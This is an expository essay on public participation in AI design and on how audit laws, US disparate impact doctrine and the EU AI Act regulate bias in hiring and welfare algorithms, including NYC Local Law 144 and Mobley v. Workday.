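In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Mona Sloane and colleagues argue that companies can use participation to make a system look more legitimate without giving anything up, a practice they call "participation-washing". They point out that many people already contribute to machine learning, often without being paid or even knowing it. For example, people who solve picture puzzles to prove they are human may be labelling training data. Sloane and colleagues want companies to recognise this as work, get people's consent, pay them fairly, and build long-term relationships with communities instead of consulting them briefly.

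Abeba Birhane and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, share many of these concerns in *Power to the People?* (2022). They warn that organisations can co-opt participation for their own ends, and that people who are included may still have no influence. They also regard declining to take part as a form of participation. But declining achieves little if the organisation goes ahead anyway and those who declined still have to live with the system.

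Payment alone does not answer the first criticism. The participants in Pittsburgh received wages but no share in the algorithm. Many of the Māori speakers were unpaid, but their own tribes owned the recordings. Unpaid work is easier to justify when the people who do it control the result. If Te Hiku had sold the recordings to Lionbridge, the speakers' unpaid work would look exploitative.

Participants in the Amsterdam, Pittsburgh and Anthropic cases all changed something, so the charge of tokenism doesn't quite fit, but none of them could refuse the system. Te Hiku comes closest to avoiding all three criticisms, because its owners could have refused to build anything. Individual speakers still depend on the organisation to represent them well, and technology that draws on many contributors does not solve this problem by itself. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes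 AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute, and suggests that contributors could vote on how to use the result. In the experiments, however, the researchers assembled and ran everything themselves.

Companies have several reasons for limiting how much say they give affected people. Lara Groves and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts for *Going Public*, a study of commercial AI labs. The interviewees thought participation would help make AI good for society, but it was expensive, and the few people who worked on it were scattered around their companies. Some also worried about exploiting participants. Labs had little incentive to publish their work on participation, so others could not learn from it. A lab that builds a general-purpose model often doesn't know how customers will use it, which makes it hard to decide whom to invite.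 As a result, labs ran small projects that gave participants no power to make decisions.

The last difficulty applies much less to a company that sells a hiring test or a city that screens welfare claims, because those organisations know whom their systems affect and can often contact those people. If they consult them but give them no part in decisions, the likelier reasons are cost and a wish to stay in control.

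### Settling disagreements

Participants also disagree, so an organisation that combines their views must choose a method, and the choice can change the outcome. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. But if someone removes C from the list, A beats B by three votes to two. Whoever draws up the list can therefore influence the result by adding an option that is nobody's first choice. This risk matters little in Pittsburgh, where the list contains every eligible recipient, but it would matter if a company chose which fairness measures to put to a vote.

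*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way for citizens to divide public money. It builds on a voting rule called the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. With 100 voters and €100,000, each has €1,000. If 60 people want one set of projects, 40 want another, and each project costs €20,000, the larger group can pay for three projects and the smaller group for two. In an ordinary vote, the larger group could win all five. The new method also gives part of the budget to values that a citizens' committee has chosen, so the committee's deliberation affects the spending along with the votes.

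This is a good way to divide things like donations or training data for different dialects, but it doesn't help when everyone must live under a single rule. If one group of defendants wants equalized odds and another wants predictive parity, a risk score cannot normally satisfy both when base rates differ. A developer therefore can't avoid the choice by adopting everyone's test. Some participants in the credit-rating study required a model to pass only a certain number of their tests, but a lender could then choose which tests its model fails.

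A vote is also a poor way to decide whether a minority may be treated unjustly, because the majority can vote to place most of the errors on the minority. Lee and colleagues suggest letting participants choose only among policies that fit principles everyone could accept. If the organisation writes those principles alone, however, it regains much of the power it gave away.

Discussion can resolve some disagreements that voting only records. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that people who at first wanted resources for their own area began to consider poverty elsewhere as they compared options. But if people's views change, a model of their old choices goes out of date, and the organisation has to ask them again. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of repeated consultation when it produces nothing they can see. Both voting systems try to prevent this. The software in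 Pittsburgh shows how each group ranked a recommended recipient, and *Komitee Equal Shares* gives every participant a receipt listing what their part of the budget paid for.

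## Audit laws and anti-discrimination rules

People affected by an AI system can seldom refuse it, but legislatures can regulate the companies that sell it. New York City requires employers to publish how their hiring software scores on a fairness measure the city chose. American discrimination law lets rejected applicants sue over unequal results, and courts decide how to measure the inequality. The EU's AI Act will require companies to check high-risk systems for bias before selling them. Only New York's law takes the choice of measure away from companies, and few employers have published anything under it. Lawsuits are a greater threat to vendors than this law, but the federal government has turned against disparate impact, the legal doctrine best suited to cases about algorithms.

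### New York City's audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

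The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. Auditors need no licence, and the employer or vendor chooses and pays them.

The city's rules require the auditor to calculate impact ratios. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, such as black women. The pymetrics audit left out these combinations.

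Many tools score people instead of selecting them, so the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 55 of the men and 45 of the women score above it. The published ratio for women is 45 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.82. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and eight of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, which the audit does not have to report.

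The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.25 and keep using the tool. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and nobody has to check whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. The racial categories come from the federal EEO-1 form, so the city may need to write its own list if the EEOC abolishes the form.

An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several of a vendor's customers, provided it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose a large employer selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, while a small one selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The pooled ratio is 0.94, although the small employer's own ratio is 0.40. The research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, had described the law as making employers account for how their systems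 treat the actual population of job seekers, but a pooled audit can fail to do this.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they can leave out some past data, such as particular periods, if they disclose it, and that the rules do not specify how they should get access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect. Data on race are often missing because many applicants don't state it, and the city does not let auditors guess it, although Meta does so for its housing advertisements. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of data and the choice of groups among the problems that other cities should fix. The gaps they describe are real, although they work for Eticas, an auditing company that would gain from broader requirements.

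The law's most important limit is that it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection settled on a definition of that phrase after two drafts and several hearings, CIO Dive reported. Under the final rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside a résumé and an interview can decide that the score matters no more than the interview, and that the law therefore does not apply.

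### What employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents, as a job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices about the tools from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fall outside the definition. An outsider cannot tell these employers from ones that ignored the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools are reasonably even-handed, or that employers with worse results chose not to publish.

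Employers have a reason not to publish, because a rejected applicant could use a low ratio as evidence in a lawsuit. The penalty for not publishing is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A year of daily violations could cost as much as $546,500 (500 + 364 × 1,500), but only if the city finds them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that New York City was failing to find violations of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller calling enforcement "ineffective". The city department that enforces the law mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, three quarters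 of the calls never reached the right office. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department promised to adopt most of the recommendations. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. Neither step changes the definition that lets employers exempt themselves. The city could instead require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, and check a sample of the statements. A missing audit would then be a clear violation.

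### Mobley v. Workday

Disparate impact law makes an employer liable for unequal results that it cannot justify. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where the company had required a high-school diploma and an intelligence test for jobs in which neither was significantly related to performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The person suing does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, which matters for software because a model has no intentions and the employer may not know how it works.

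The leading case on hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells human resources software to thousands of employers. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports his claim that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is black, over 40 and disabled. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

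Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, agreed that it was not an employment agency either, because Mobley had not shown that it found workers for companies. She also dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. But she held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it some of the work of rejecting candidates. A company that sells a spreadsheet would not be liable just because a recruiter uses it to sort applicants.

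Disagreement over whether the vendor or the employer should be responsible for a biased model helped block a compromise in Colorado. Under Lin's reasoning in the ruling, both can be liable.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's software had not recommended since September 2020. Workday objected that the group could be enormous, saying employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period. Lin did not accept the scale of the alleged discrimination as a reason not to notify people. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May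 Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Lin, at a hearing, called this argument "odd" for a company based in California.

No court appears to have decided since then whether the software discriminates. In the early rulings, the court assumed that Mobley's account was true and considered only whether the conduct he described would break the law. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a computer made it, but the computer may only have applied an employer's minimum requirement. Workday says that its tools look at qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions. The age claim has a further weakness because two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims over age.

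The case also shows a gap in New York City's law. An employer could have had Workday's tools audited as the city requires and still learned nothing about age bias, the basis of the group claim.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and other federal agencies to make disparate impact cases a low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. Complainants could still sue, but they had to find and pay for their own lawyers.

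The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the June opinion against the Uniform Guidelines, gives the fullest account of the government's reasons. Its central argument is that almost every job requirement affects some group more than others, so an employer who fears a lawsuit will adjust decisions by race until the results look balanced across groups. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the Office argues that the government therefore may not push employers to do so either.

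The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had done better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself illegal discrimination.

The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination, with three limits:

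- An employer would need only a rational business reason for a practice. Tests and similar requirements would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary.
- The person suing would have to prove that the particular practice, and not something else, caused the gap.
- That person would also have to identify an alternative that causes a smaller gap and serves the employer equally well, including on cost.

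The last limit would matter a great deal for algorithms. Suppose a vendor has a model that is 80% accurate with an impact ratio of 0.70, and could retrain it to be 79.5% accurate with a ratio of 0.95. Some judges might consider the retrained model just as good, but on the Office's reading, even a reasonable dispute about whether it works as well would defeat the claim. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) studied 15 American legal actions and named the search for equally accurate, less discriminatory algorithms as one of five areas where lawyers need more help from researchers.

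The opinion also creates a risk for vendors that try to reduce a gap. The Office considers even a race-neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. HireVue and pymetrics described removing inputs linked to race until a model's results were more even, which could count as such a change. However, in *Ricci*, the Court objected to discarding results after people had taken the exam, and said employers may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. A vendor that adjusts a model before any applicant uses it has a good argument that it is doing that.

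The worry about quotas is reasonable, and the Supreme Court has voiced it too. But the Office's remedy fits poorly with the law. Title VII refers to a practice that "causes a disparate impact" and does not mention intent. In *Griggs*, the employer lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that intent was a serious possibility there, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court narrowed a voting rights law in a similar way. The Court may eventually do the same to Title VII, but has not yet.

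### What applicants and states can still do

According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims remain available. The Office expressly left age discrimination aside because the Constitution treats age differently from race. Mobley's race claim is therefore more vulnerable to the government's argument than his age claim.

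The EEOC files too few lawsuits to have challenged most biased algorithms in court. It filed about 97 on the substance of discrimination law in the 2026 fiscal year, which Littler (2026) describes as similar to the year before. Losing its investigations matters more, because the agency can demand a company's records before anyone sues. An applicant must first notice that an algorithm was involved and then persuade a judge that the claim is plausible. Mobley could point to more than 100 rejections, but most applicants have far less evidence.

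States have filled part of the gap. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and has required them to notify staff and applicants about its use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). California's rules on automated hiring require employers to keep the relevant data for four years, so people who sue have records to examine. But the April 2025 order also directed the attorney general to look for grounds to challenge state disparate impact laws, so these protections may end up in court.

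### Duties before sale in the EU

Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must adequately represent the people on whom customers will use the system. Developers record their tests for discriminatory effects in a technical file, which regulators can demand. Developers choose the fairness measure themselves unless a harmonised standard specifies one.

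European companies have had trouble testing for racial bias because data protection law tightly restricts information about race, religion, health and sexual orientation. It treats sex and age less strictly, so companies could already test for sex and age bias. The AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems use the restricted data to find and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to those that develop or use other AI.

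A company may use the restricted data only if other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not work. It must limit and record who has access, share the data with nobody else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. These conditions protect people whose race or health is on file but make it hard for an outsider to repeat the test.

The Act also requires some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. As adopted in 2024, this duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong and what they would do about it, and send the results to a regulator. A city with a welfare model like Amsterdam's would have to do this, but an ordinary private employer using hiring software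 would not. The Act suggests involving affected people in the assessment but does not require it.

Most of these duties have not taken effect. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 and national governments did so on 29 June, weeks before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus comes into force, with the wider permission to use sensitive data |
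| 2 August 2026 | The original start date for most high-risk systems, now postponed |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and welfare |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Companies may therefore use sensitive data to look for bias now, but developers of hiring software don't have to look for it until December 2027. The European Union attributed the delay mainly to late standards and late national preparations. Companies that worried about having to comply without knowing how had a fair complaint, but applicants bear the consequences of a delay they did not cause.

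A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design, unless it is meant for public authorities. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements. Many vendors will want to update their models, and buyers may prefer a product that complies, but the exemption still gives vendors a reason to avoid significant changes to an old model, even if a better one would be fairer.

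### Who chooses, pays, sees and sues

| | New York's Local Law 144 | US disparate impact law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the measure | The city | Each side's experts argue for one and the court decides | The developer, unless a standard settles it |
| Who pays for the test | The employer or vendor | Each side pays its own experts | The developer, which usually tests its own system |
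| Who sees the result | Anyone, if the employer posts it | The two sides and the court, with some evidence often sealed | Regulators, with some information for customers |
| Who can act on it | The city can fine an employer for not auditing, but not for a bad ratio | Applicants, some state agencies and, in principle, the EEOC | National regulators can fine the company |

Under the EU's AI Act, a person harmed by a high-risk system can complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of the decision, but has no right to compensation. To get compensation, the person has to sue under ordinary equality law, where the defendant must disprove discrimination once there is enough evidence to presume it. That evidence is difficult to get, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed law that would have helped people obtain it from AI companies. Public equality bodies can request documents that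 the AI Act requires, and the Digital Omnibus makes national regulators get them from the company if necessary.

The three approaches would work better together. Applicants could learn from a published ratio that they have a reason to sue, and a lawsuit attaches a consequence to a bad ratio, which New York's law does not. The technical file could then show whether the developer knew about the problem.

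### Too little, or too much

Critics think audit laws certify too little. New York's audit uses the same ratio as the four-fifths rule and has the same weaknesses, but employers may advertise it as proof that a tool is fair. Defenders can reply that even a narrow measure is useful if everyone must publish it in the same form. *Gender Shades* reported little more than error rates by group, and the companies it tested improved their products within months. But the researchers chose the test and named the companies regardless of the results, whereas New York's employers largely decide whether their results become public.

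Small firms complain instead that an audit costs about the same for a company with 20 applicants as for one with 20,000, and that few small companies employ anyone who understands fairness measures. The European Union accepted part of this argument. It lets all small and medium-sized developers set up a simpler quality management system, and it caps fines at a lower level for them and for somewhat larger companies.

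Much of the cost can fall on vendors instead. A vendor with 200 customers could recover the cost of a hypothetical $20,000 audit by charging each customer $100. Pooling data from a vendor's customers can hide one employer's bad results, but a small employer usually has too few applicants to measure a gap reliably. The law could therefore require a full audit from the vendor and separate figures only from employers with enough applicants. Audits would still burden small vendors more than large ones, and some might leave the market, but a biased model does the same harm to an applicant it rejects when a small company built it.

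### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client, even without owning shares in it. New York's independence rules do not address this. Financial auditing has the same problem. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) models algorithm audits on financial audits, with criteria set in advance. In the United States, public companies must change the lead partner on their audit every five years, and a national board inspects the audit firms. Similar rules for algorithm audits would help, although financial auditors have missed large frauds despite them.

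A stronger reform would stop companies from choosing their auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen set of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

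A city could copy most of Gujarat's approach by charging vendors a fee, assigning auditors itself and repeating a sample of the tests. New York's auditors have less reason to falsify a ratio than Gujarat's did, because Gujarat had a legal limit for pollution and New York has no pass mark for fairness. They have more reason to accept a convenient choice of data. Repeating the test would catch that only if the second auditor could choose the data independently.

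### Access for outside researchers

Researchers can run some tests without a company's permission, such as sending invented applications and comparing the results, as they have long done with human recruiters. American researchers used to fear prosecution for this, because job websites ban fake profiles and a computer crime law punishes unauthorised access. Christo Wilson, who later led the pymetrics audit, and a colleague challenged that law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that the law does not make it a crime merely to break a website's terms of service. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

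Tests with invented applicants can show whether a name or an age changes a score, but researchers need real records to see how a tool treats actual applicants. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some data from very large online platforms and search engines, and lawmakers could create a similar right for hiring software. The AI Act's ban on sharing sensitive data would be an obstacle, because it would stop the company from handing over the records that matter most. One solution would be for researchers to choose the measure and write the test, and for the company to run it on its own records under a regulator's supervision. The researchers would receive only the totals for each group.
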